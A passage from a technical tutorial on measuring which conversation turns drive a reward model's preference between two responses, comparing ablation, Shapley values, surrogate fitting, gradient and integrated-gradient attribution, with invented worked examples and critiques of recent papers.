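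The two versions have different histories, so any part of the score that depends only on the context no longer cancels in the training loss. The model therefore has to learn something about how whole conversations compare, which it doesn't learn from ordinary pairs.

Li, Zhang and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 from the Skywork preference dataset and trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B. They trained a second model on the Skywork pairs alone. Each model then chose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn of three-turn chatbot conversations. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the finished conversations in both orders and preferred those guided by the *MUSIC* model, generally by a wider margin with more candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn benchmark, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%, with most of the improvement in reasoning (78.6% to 82.5%).

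These results show better agreement with a judge, but they don't show that the model uses early turns more. The gain on single-turn questions suggests that the extra data improved the model more generally. Gemini, the judge, also wrote the new training conversations, so the reward model may have learned some of its preferences. Adding 31,000 synthetic pairs that differ only in the last turn would have been a useful control. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the one with less data was trained on each pair about 2.2 times, compared with 1.5 for the other.

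Another problem with the new pairs is that a reward model can often pick the better conversation from its final exchange alone, because the assistant in the rejected version misses the point at every simulated turn, including the last. Pairs that end with the same exchange and differ only in an earlier reply would remove this shortcut. The wheelchair and runner conversations could be used to train a model that scores only the final reply, as well as to test it.

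## Measuring turns that work together

The deciding fact appears exactly once in the wheelchair and runner conversations. But in real conversations, people repeat themselves, assistants repeat what people tell them, and one message often matters only because of another. Removing one turn at a time can then make an effect look too small or too large.

In the peanut conversation, the effect disappears completely. Each statement has a leave-one-out effect of 0, yet deleting both lowers the margin by 1.0.

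Turns that depend on each other cause the opposite error. Suppose the Lisbon user says in one message that her father uses a wheelchair and in another that he is coming to the museum with her. The two facts are a reason to avoid stairs only when combined. If deleting either message lowers the margin by 1.0, deleting both also lowers it by 1.0, but the leave-one-out effects add up to 2.0.

| Margin (invented numbers) | Peanut conversation | Wheelchair conversation |
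|---|---|---|
| Both messages kept | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the earlier message kept | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Only the later message kept | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Neither message kept | −0.1 | −0.1 |

### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit among players who win something together in a game. Applied to a conversation, the method starts with all the removable turns taken out and puts them back one at a time in a random order, each in its original place. A turn's contribution is the change in margin when it goes back in. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders.

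Let $N$ be the set of $n$ removable turns, and let $v(S)$ be the margin when only the turns in $S$ are back in place. The Shapley value of turn $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that does not include turn $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of turns in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the turns in $S$ go back before turn $i$.

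For the two peanut statements there are only two orders. A statement that goes back first raises the margin from −0.1 to 0.9, and one that goes back second changes nothing:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.9 - (-0.1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.9 - 0.9\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0 + 0) = 0.5$$

The other statement also gets 0.5, and the two values add up to 1.0, the effect of deleting both. Shapley values always sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty set. A turn that never changes the margin gets zero, and turns that always contribute equally get equal values. Shapley values are also additive, so a turn's value for the margin equals its value for A's score minus its value for B's. One set of scoring runs therefore gives all three values.

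The wheelchair messages also get 0.5 each, although they work in the opposite way. A separate calculation can distinguish the two cases:

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This interaction is −1.0 for the peanut statements, which repeat each other, and +1.0 for the wheelchair messages, which work only together. It would be 0 if the two turns' effects added up. An ablation study that reports Shapley values should also report interactions, at least for pairs of turns that a reader has marked as related.

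### Too many subsets, and strange ones

An exact calculation requires the margin for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ turns, which is 1,024 subsets for ten turns and about a million for twenty. Each subset requires two scores, one for each response.

A researcher can make this practical by drawing random orders and averaging each turn's contributions over them. With twenty turns, 100 orders require scoring at most 1,902 different contexts. In the peanut example, a statement's contribution in each order is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.05.

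But many subsets are conversations that nobody would have. Suppose a user and an assistant alternate for ten turns before the user's latest message. Only 89 of the 1,024 subsets of those turns, or 9%, keep the two speakers alternating. The rest start with the assistant or have two or more messages in a row from one speaker, and many contain replies to questions that have been removed. A Shapley value therefore partly reflects how the reward model scores broken transcripts.

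Treating each user message and its reply as one unit keeps user and assistant turns alternating, but the result no longer separates the effect of the message from that of the reply. It also turns ten turns into five exchanges, which have 32 subsets, few enough to score them all.

Another solution is to replace turns instead of removing them. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) does this with an agent's actions in reinforcement learning, to find which ones led to its reward. The method swaps some of the actions for ones drawn from a baseline policy and simulates what follows. The other actions stay as recorded as long as the agent is in the same situation as before. Otherwise the policy chooses again, so every sequence is one that could really happen.

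Their tests used small artificial environments, where a simulation can easily return to the recorded situation by chance. A conversation almost never returns to it, so after the first replaced reply, the assistant would have to regenerate nearly everything. The values would then include the effects of the new replies, as in replay.

### Shapley values as training rewards

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to train a reward model rather than to explain one. Its agent plays a role in simulated social situations from the SOTOPIA benchmark, such as selling furniture with a missing handle. SOTOPIA scores the whole conversation, but training works better with a reward for each utterance.

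The players in this game are the agent's utterances. To value a set of them, Feng and colleagues build a history containing only those utterances and the partner's replies to them, then let two language models continue the conversation to its end. The set's value is the average SOTOPIA score of the simulated conversations, so it measures how promising the history is for what comes next rather than how good a particular reply is. The SOTOPIA score combines goal completion with measures such as the relationship between the speakers. Feng and colleagues sample up to 200 subsets per dialogue and simulate only two continuations for each, so the individual values must be noisy.

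In their worked example, Mia wants to finish a video game before she helps Benjamin with a speech. The value is 5.0 with none of her four utterances and 8.0 with all of them. Her most concrete offer is to finish in five minutes and then write an outline. This offer raises the value by 2.5 on its own but by only 1.2 when added to her other utterances, presumably because they include an earlier version of the same offer. Its Shapley value is 1.5, half of the total gain of 3.0.

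Feng and colleagues then rescale the values within each dialogue from 0 to 10. Mia's closing remark has a Shapley value of 0.3 but gets a training reward of 0, because it is the lowest of the four. A harmful utterance could also get 0, so the rescaling removes the difference between slightly helpful and harmful utterances.

On the 14 hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent scored 7.18 out of 10 for reaching its goal, compared with 6.68 for an earlier method in which a language model assigns credit directly. A version that used simulated continuations to value each utterance alone, without the Shapley calculation, scored 6.89. That version achieved about two-fifths of the improvement without dividing credit among utterances that work together. The remaining difference of 0.29 is weak evidence for Shapley values because there were so few scenarios.

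### Deleting every mention of a fact

A researcher who already knows which fact matters can avoid testing most of these subsets by deleting every turn that states it. *TPBench* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) compared this with deleting a single turn, but measured the accuracy of a language model's answers rather than reward scores.

Park and colleagues took their dialogues from SGD and MultiWOZ, two collections in which a user arranges things like hotels and train journeys. At some point the user changes a detail, such as the price range. Llama 3.1 8B reads the dialogue and gives the current value of that detail. The researchers first deleted only the update turn, in which the user makes the change, and then deleted it together with every turn by either speaker that stated the new value. Each deletion had a matched control.

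| Turns deleted | Accuracy on SGD | Accuracy on MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.801 |
| Update turn | 0.508 | 0.391 |
| One irrelevant turn | 0.672 | 0.801 |
| Update turn and all turns stating the new value | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| The same number of irrelevant turns | 0.648 | 0.811 |

Deleting the update turn lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points on SGD and 41.0 on MultiWOZ. Deleting all the evidence lowered it by 57.8 and 79.2 points relative to the controls. Deleting the update turn alone therefore produced only 28% of the full effect on SGD and about half of it on MultiWOZ.

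Repetition probably accounts for much of the gap. The system, which plays the assistant's part, stated the new value in 80% of the SGD dialogues and 67% of the MultiWOZ ones, often to confirm it. In 53% of the SGD dialogues, the update turn didn't contain the complete value. The user may have been accepting something the system had proposed, in which case the system's turn was more informative.

The near-zero accuracy after the larger deletion is expected because the new value no longer appeared anywhere in the dialogue. With the full dialogue, Llama gave the old value, which the user had replaced, in 9% of SGD cases and 6% of MultiWOZ cases. This rose to 23% and 29% without the update turn, and to 45% and 48% without any of the evidence. Llama almost never declined to answer.

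A reward model could behave in a similar way, which would make a deletion harder to interpret. In the version of the peanut conversation where the user first writes "no peanuts" and later "peanuts are fine after all", deleting the later message leaves a user who wants no peanuts, rather than one with no stated preference. A good reward model should now strongly prefer the peanut-free recipe. The change in margin then depends on both statements, so the study should also report the margin with both removed.

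Unlike Llama's answers, this margin wouldn't necessarily collapse when every mention of the fact is deleted, because the reward model scores both recipes whatever the conversation contains and may score one higher for other reasons. The margin that remains after the deletions measures that difference, so it is the right baseline for the effect of the fact.

### Fitting a formula to random ablations

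Deleting every mention works only if the researcher knows what to look for. Otherwise, they can delete many random combinations of turns and fit a simple formula, called a surrogate, that predicts the results. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *ContextCite* to find which sentences of a document led a language model to write a particular statement.

Their method splits the context into $d$ parts, usually sentences. For each ablation, every part has an even chance of staying or going. The language model then calculates the probability $p$ of the original statement given what is left. After a few dozen ablations, the method fits

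$$\hat{g}(z) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{g}(z)$ is the prediction for $\log(p/(1-p))$. Each weight $w_i$ is the attribution for part $i$. LASSO fits the weights by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and this penalty sets most of them to exactly zero.

With the penalty, a study can use fewer ablations than there are parts. In one example, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that, in theory, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of parts that matter but only with the logarithm of the total number of parts. They also found that only a few sentences usually matter for any one statement.

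For a reward model, the margin replaces the language model's log-odds. The researcher scores responses A and B in each shortened context, subtracts B's score from A's to get the margin, and fits the same formula to the margins. The margins need no conversion because, under the Bradley-Terry model, they are already the log-odds that people prefer A to B.

The formula can also be fitted to a single response's raw score, but the weights would then include whatever the model adds for the context alone. That amount cancels in the margin between two responses' scores.

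Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests to check whether attributions predict the effects of real ablations. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is how much the log-probability of the statement falls when the $k$ parts with the highest scores are removed. A larger drop means the method found parts that matter more. The linear datamodeling score is calculated on new random ablations. The attributions of the parts that remain in each ablation are added up, and the score is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities.

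With 32 ablations per context, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out effects, attention, gradients and text similarity for two language models on three datasets. Attention came close with Llama 3 8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out on the first test when only one sentence is removed ($k = 1$), because leave-one-out tries every single removal and picks the one with the largest effect. It has no such guarantee when three or five sentences are removed at once.

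Both tests also work for margins. The first removes the turns with the largest positive weights and measures how far A's lead falls. The second compares predicted and actual margins over new random subsets, but the peanut example shows that this is not enough on its own. Without a penalty, fitting the formula to all four subsets gives a weight of 0.5 for each statement and a constant of 0.15.

| Statements kept | Actual margin | Predicted margin |
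|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| One | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Neither | −0.1 | 0.15 |

Every prediction is off by 0.25, despite a high rank correlation of 0.82 over the four subsets. The formula also predicts that the peanut-free recipe wins even when the conversation never mentions peanuts. Reporting the average error and the share of correctly predicted winners would reveal both problems.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the method may fail when many parts contain the same information, and a simple calculation gives reason to agree. Suppose the user writes "no peanuts" five times, and any one statement is enough for the full effect. A Shapley calculation would give each statement 0.2, for a total of 1.0. A fit to all the subsets without a penalty would give each one 0.0625, for a total of only 0.31. The weights are this small because a statement makes a difference only when the other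 four are absent, which is the case in one in sixteen subsets. LASSO's penalty would shrink them further, perhaps to zero.

With only 32 ablations, there is also a 36% chance that none of them removes all five statements. The surrogate would then be fitted without any evidence that peanuts matter, and the second test could also miss the problem if each of its new ablations left at least one statement in place. Adding some ablations that remove most of the conversation, or all the turns that appear to state the same thing, is safer.

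Another method, Kernel SHAP, favours very small and very large subsets when sampling, then gets Shapley values from a fit with the right weights for each subset size. Feng and colleagues use it in SAVOIR. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it worse than their own method at identifying important sentences, particularly with few ablations. Their comparison used the top-$k$ test, which doesn't check whether credit is divided correctly among repeated statements.

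### Tracing a fact through the assistant's replies

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, applied ContextCite and several other methods to conversations, mostly with an assistant that uses tools. Like Cohen-Wang and colleagues, they explain text that a language model wrote, not a reward score.

One of their examples is an airline conversation in which the assistant promises that the customer's travel insurance "will provide a full refund". The promise depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling, mentioned five turns earlier, and on a booking record that the assistant found with an ID from near the start. Between the customer giving that reason and the promise, the assistant had worked out that the customer was eligible. A single round of attribution put most of the weight on the message just before the promise, which confirmed the cancellation but contained nothing about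 insurance.

Once the assistant has restated or combined earlier information, later text can draw on the restatement, and the original source gets little credit. Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse, and they address it by repeating the attribution. Their program finds up to three earlier turns that best explain the target text. If one of them is an assistant message, the program looks for the turns that explain that message, and so on until it reaches something the user wrote. It traces a tool's output to the assistant message that requested it.

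They tested this on 493 pieces of text from ConFETTI, a set of conversations, and on a larger set with longer chains. The table gives ConFETTI averages over four language models. "Link accuracy" is an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted links between turns that are correct with the share of correct links that the method found. "Sources found" is the share of original sources that the method reached.

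| Method | Link accuracy, one round | Link accuracy, repeated | Sources found, one round | Sources found, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 38.4 | 70.3 | 33.7% | 91.9% |
| Ablation (ContextCite) | 38.1 | 65.8 | 39.1% | 83.9% |
| Semantic retrieval | 26.7 | 37.4 | 58.5% | 80.7% |

Semantic retrieval compares the meaning of two passages without using the language model. It is good at finding the original source in one round, since the source and the final text are often about the same thing, but poor at identifying the steps between them. Attention and ablation are about equally good at finding the links in one round, and repetition greatly improves both. Part of this improvement comes from a fixed rule that links tool outputs to requests, and ordinary chats have no such links.

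Attention's small lead over ablation doesn't mean that attention better identifies what affects the model. Language models produced the benchmark's correct answers by reading the conversations, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure agreement with those annotations, not with the tested model's internal causes. If the tested model ignored the customer's health reason and promised the refund out of habit, ablation would correctly show that the reason had no effect, but its score would drop because the annotations say otherwise. On the larger dataset, ablation also had better link accuracy for two of the four models.

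The ablation method was also at a disadvantage because Tang and colleagues used 64 ablations for each attribution, while a ConFETTI conversation has a median of 77 sentences. With 77 unknown weights and 64 measurements, many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and Tang and colleagues warn that LASSO will return just a few non-zero weights. Returning so few is harmless if only a few sentences matter, as in the documents that Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied. But in a conversation full of confirmations and summaries, LASSO may pick one of several equivalent sentences more or less arbitrarily.

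Ablating whole turns avoids most of this difficulty. ConFETTI conversations average 17 turns, so 64 ablations would give several measurements per weight, and the fit might not need a penalty. Ablation is also fast enough for a study of a few thousand pairs, though slow for a live system. One round took 9.5 seconds per target with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.2 seconds for attention.

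Repeating the attribution is harder for a reward model, because it didn't write the assistant's earlier messages. Only the first round could use the margin, to find the turns that affect the comparison between A and B. If one of these turns is an assistant message, such as a summary of the user's dietary needs, explaining where it came from requires the probability that a language model would write it. The chain would then combine effects on two models, measured in different units, so it could identify the user message behind the summary but couldn't give that message a share of the margin.

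## Gradient attribution summed over turns

Gradients are much cheaper to compute than ablations, but they answer a narrower question.

A transformer turns each token into an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers, and the gradient gives the exact rate at which the reward score changes with tiny changes to those numbers. Editing the text can't produce such small changes, because an edit swaps whole tokens and a deletion may remove a dozen at once. The gradient for "wheelchair" in the Lisbon conversation is therefore only an estimate of how the score would change if the user had left the word out.

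### Three formulas

Let $\mathbf{e}_j$ be the embedding of context token $j$, let $\nabla_j$ be the gradient with respect to it, and let $m$ be the margin of response A over response B. The reward model reads the token twice, once in the input that ends with A and once in the input that ends with B, so the gradient of the margin is a difference:

$$\nabla_j m = \nabla_j\, r(x, A) - \nabla_j\, r(x, B)$$

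This takes two backward passes. Differentiating A's score alone would mix in $c(x)$, the context-only part of the score, which cancels in the margin.

There are two simple ways to reduce this list of numbers to one number per token:

$$\text{gradient norm}_j = \lVert \nabla_j m \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input}_j = \nabla_j m \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. The dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the results. For example, if an embedding has two entries, 0.5 and −1, and the gradient's entries are 0.4 and 0.1, the norm is 0.41 and the dot product is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

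The norm shows how strongly the margin responds to a small change, but not whether the token pushes the margin toward A or B. The product's sign shows that direction. The product estimates how far the margin would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant.

Integrated gradients avoid that assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline input, in which $\mathbf{e}'_j$ takes the place of $\mathbf{e}_j$, and average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

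$$\text{IG}_j = (\mathbf{e}_j - \mathbf{e}'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_j m\big(\mathbf{e}' + \alpha(\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{e}')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{e}'$ are all the context embeddings together, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change, so the attributions obey a rule called completeness:

$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j = m(\mathbf{e}) - m(\mathbf{e}')$$

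A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the attributions sum to the measured difference and using more points if they don't.

### From tokens to turns

A turn's total is the sum of its tokens' signed attributions. With integrated gradients, the turn totals still sum to the difference in margin between the real input and the baseline. The markers that the chat template inserts should be the same in both, so that their attributions are zero.

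| Invented numbers | Tokens | Signed total | Signed value per token | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's wheelchair message | 12 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 1.10 |
| Assistant's list of museums | 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 | 2.00 |
| Assistant's reply "The second one" | 4 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.40 |

The absolute total favours long turns because positive and negative attributions can't cancel. Each of the 200 tokens in the museum list has an attribution of either 0.01 or -0.01. With random signs, these would typically add up to about plus or minus 0.14 (0.01 times the square root of 200), but their absolute values add up to 2.00, nearly twice the figure for the wheelchair message. Gradient norms also favour long turns because they are never negative.

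Dividing each turn's total by its token count corrects for this but makes very short turns look important. The turn "The second one" has the highest value per token, although its total is less than half that of the wheelchair message. Reporting both values lets a reader compare them.

Signed totals have a weakness too, because opposite effects cancel. Suppose the user writes that her father uses a wheelchair but can manage a few stairs. If the part about the wheelchair contributes +0.6 and the part about the stairs −0.6, the total is zero. That is correct as a measure of whether the whole message favours the step-free route, but it hides that both parts contributed. When a signed total is close to zero, a large absolute total indicates that opposite effects may have cancelled.

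### A zero gradient on a turn that matters

The peanut conversation shows how a plain gradient can miss a relevant turn completely. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the first and second "no peanuts" statements are present and 0 if they are absent. This formula reproduces all four margins from the previous section:

$$m(x_1, x_2) = -0.1 + \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

With both statements present, $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, above the cap of 1. Lowering either variable slightly leaves the sum above the cap, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. The margin has saturated, so any method based only on its slope at this point gives both statements zero attribution.

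Integrated gradients start from (0, 0), where neither statement is present, and raise both variables together. Until each reaches 0.5, the margin rises at a rate of 1 with respect to each variable. After that it stays flat. Each statement therefore gets

$$1 \times \int_0^{0.5} 1 \, d\alpha = 0.5$$

and the two values sum to 1.0, the difference between 0.9 and −0.1. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable version of this example to argue against plain gradients.

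For the two wheelchair messages that matter only together, the margin is $-0.1 + x_1 x_2$. Both gradients at (1, 1) equal 1, so their sum of 2 overstates the combined effect of 1, just as the leave-one-out effects did. Integrated gradients again give each message 0.5.

These values match the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. Suppose the second peanut statement is more emphatic, so that $x_2$ rises from 0 to 3 instead of to 1. The sum then reaches the cap a quarter of the way along the straight line, so the first statement gets 0.25 and the second 0.75. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because either statement reaches the cap on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example and call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

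They also prove that integrated gradients are the only single-path method that always gives equal credit to interchangeable inputs with equal values. This is a good reason to prefer the straight line to other paths, but the method still rests on assumptions because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, such proofs fix the class of methods in advance.

### Choosing a baseline

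Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't show which one is right. A baseline for a dialogue should remove the information in the turns and leave the two responses unchanged.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the natural limit of unimportance. Another option is the padding token, which software uses to fill unused space. It has a real embedding, but it rarely if ever appears in the middle of a message in training.

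Neutral text is the most natural baseline but the hardest to build, because the method pairs tokens by position and so needs a baseline with the same number of tokens as the original. Depending on the baseline's wording, "wheelchair" might be paired with "weather" or with "the", and its attribution would change. Turn totals should depend less on these pairings than the attributions of single tokens do.

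If the baseline changes only one turn, such as by replacing the wheelchair message with the runner message, completeness guarantees that the turn's total attribution equals the effect of that counterfactual edit on the score. Scoring the two versions directly would give the same number with much less computation, so integrated gradients add only the division of that total among words. If the baseline changes several turns at once, the path also determines how much credit each turn gets.

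Another problem is that the points between the baseline and the input, such as the midpoint between the embeddings of "wheelchair" and the padding token, usually don't correspond to any word. The model was never trained on these points, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles language.

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far such points lie from the nearest real word, then built paths that stay closer to real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) similarly searches for real words near evenly spaced points on the line. Sanyal and Ren tested their paths on three small language models trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For one model and dataset, removing the 20% of words with the highest attributions lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.31 with their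 paths, 0.25 with straight lines and 0.11 with gradient times input.

In the reported results, the new paths did better in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, they also stayed much closer to real words than the straight line did, but removing the words they ranked highest had less effect (0.20, against 0.23 for the straight line). Staying near real words seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee better attributions. For a reward model, the simplest precaution is to compute turn totals with two or three baselines and distrust any ranking that changes between them.

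### Randomising the model

An attribution that explains what a model has learned should change when that learning is removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. They also compared attributions from a model trained on shuffled labels with those from a normally trained model.

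Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed when the weights were randomized, so its maps could not have depended much on what the model had learned.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but maps of absolute values still resembled the originals, and a viewer could make out the bird in the photograph. This happens because both methods multiply by the input, so a bright pixel gets a large absolute value under almost any gradient. A token with a large embedding would presumably get one too, which is another reason to keep the signs.

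The test is easy to repeat on a reward model. A researcher can replace the weights $\mathbf{w}$ of the final linear layer with random ones, then do the same to the transformer layers from top to bottom, recomputing the turn totals after each replacement. If the museum list still ranks first when all the weights are random, its rank probably comes from its length rather than from anything the model learned about preferences.

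An attribution that passes the sanity check depends on the model's weights but may still be wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results also depend on the data and the task, so a failure isn't always conclusive. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. The wheelchair and runner conversations allow a similar test for dialogue, since the researcher knows which turn should decide the comparison.

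### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

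The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves within some range around its current value. Take any two possible behaviours, such as rising and staying flat. A test that uses only the attributions will then satisfy

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising the second, each in the worst case over all the models considered. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and no such test is guaranteed to beat guessing.

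The proof assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. Bilodeau and colleagues then keep a model's behaviour fixed within the range and change it further away, between the input and the baseline, to give the attribution any value they choose. A turn could therefore have zero attribution in a model that is very sensitive to small changes in that turn, or a large attribution in a model that isn't.

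This proves that attributions alone can't establish how a model behaves unless one knows more about the model, though the attributions for a particular trained reward model may still be right. In the same paper, the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, but this helps little with turns because deleting one is a large change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods do better on real networks than in the worst case, using networks trained on tables of data and on images, but no language models. They used the methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did well on images.

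They advise defining the question exactly and then querying the model repeatedly, which for dialogue turns means ablation. With twenty turns and two responses, scoring the full conversation and each version with one turn deleted requires 42 scores. Integrated gradients with 50 points require 100 forward and backward passes. Gradients are more useful inside a long turn, where they can help identify which of several hundred words to edit first.

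### Spreading a reward over response tokens

Two methods from 2026 apply gradient attribution to reward signals, but they divide credit among the tokens of a response rather than among earlier turns. They do this to train a policy with a separate reward for every token.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use a judge that reads a question, a response and one grading criterion, then answers "True" or "False". The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For each response token $t$, they compute gradient times embedding on the log-probability of the verdict $z$, then turn the results into shares:

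$$b_t = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot \nabla_{t} \log p(z) \qquad\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the shares are. If the verdict is "True", each token gets its share of the reward for that criterion. The shares sum to 1 and are all positive, so even a token that made "True" less likely gets some credit.

The shares also depend on the judge's confidence, $p$. If "True" and "False" are the only options, the gradient of $\log p$ equals $1 - p$ times the gradient of the log-odds. If two tokens contribute 2 and 0 to the log-odds and the temperature is 1, the first token's share is 2.7 times the second's at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.99$, the ratio is 1.02, so the shares are nearly equal. Differentiating the log-odds instead would remove this dependence.

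The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on two medical and two scientific question sets. A larger language model graded the answers against written criteria.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for the whole response | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Shares from the sum of absolute gradients | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
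| Shares from the gradient norm | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Shares from gradient times embedding | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Gradient times embedding outperforms the single reward on all four sets. Zhang, Lu and colleagues claim the same for the two unsigned versions, but their comparison lists the untrained policy's scores as those of ordinary training. Both versions score lower than ordinary training's real results on HealthBench and RaR-Science.

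Even the full method's gains don't prove that its attributions are accurate. In training, each token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response, so early tokens get more credit than late ones whatever the shares are. A run with equal shares would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect alone.

P2T ("process-to-token"), which Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, starts from a process reward model that scores each step of a solution. It defines a token's influence as the fall in reward when a null token with little meaning replaces it. Doing this exactly would take a scoring run per token, so they estimate it with the gradient:

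$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_i R(E) \cdot (\mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_\varnothing)$$

$R(E)$ is the reward for the original sequence, and $E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}$ is the sequence with token $i$ replaced by the null token, whose embedding is $\mathbf{e}_\varnothing$. The estimate is gradient times input with a nonzero baseline, so it can miss repeated information in the same way.

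A maths model with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.0% accuracy across seven benchmarks when trained on final answers alone. Adding each step's reward equally to all its tokens raised this to 50.6%, and adding extra reward according to influence raised it to 53.8% with the padding token as the null token. Other choices of null token gave lower accuracy. The average embedding of the vocabulary gave 52.5%, zero gave 51.4%, and the marker that ends a turn gave 50.3%, slightly worse than using no influence scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end marker does badly because it signals a finished response, which is relevant to what the reward model scores.

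P2T uses the absolute value of each influence, so in a good step, a token that lowered the reward gets as much extra credit as one that raised it by the same amount. A version that kept the signs reached only 52.6%. If discarding the direction of an effect can improve training, better training is poor evidence that the attributions are accurate. Neither paper compares its estimates with the effect of actually replacing or deleting the tokens.

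Either method would need only modest changes to cover earlier turns. *Grad2Reward* holds the question fixed, and P2T attributes each reward only to tokens in the current step, but the same backward pass can also give gradients for the context. The researcher would differentiate the margin, keep the signs, and sum the results within each turn. For a judge that grades one response at a time, the margin would be the difference between the two responses' log-odds of "True". The researcher could then use Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests from *ContextCite* to compare the turn totals with the effects of real deletions.

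## How far attention maps can be trusted

Attention weights take even less computation to obtain than gradients, because the reward model already computes them when it scores a conversation. They are also easy to display as a heat map, with darker squares over the parts of the conversation that got more weight. But they measure something narrower than a turn's effect on the score, so the darkest squares don't necessarily mark the turns that decided it.

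### What an attention weight measures

In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head turns the hidden state at every position into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it compares the query there with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, converts the results into shares that sum to 1, and uses the shares to average the values:

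$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \mathbf{v}_j$$

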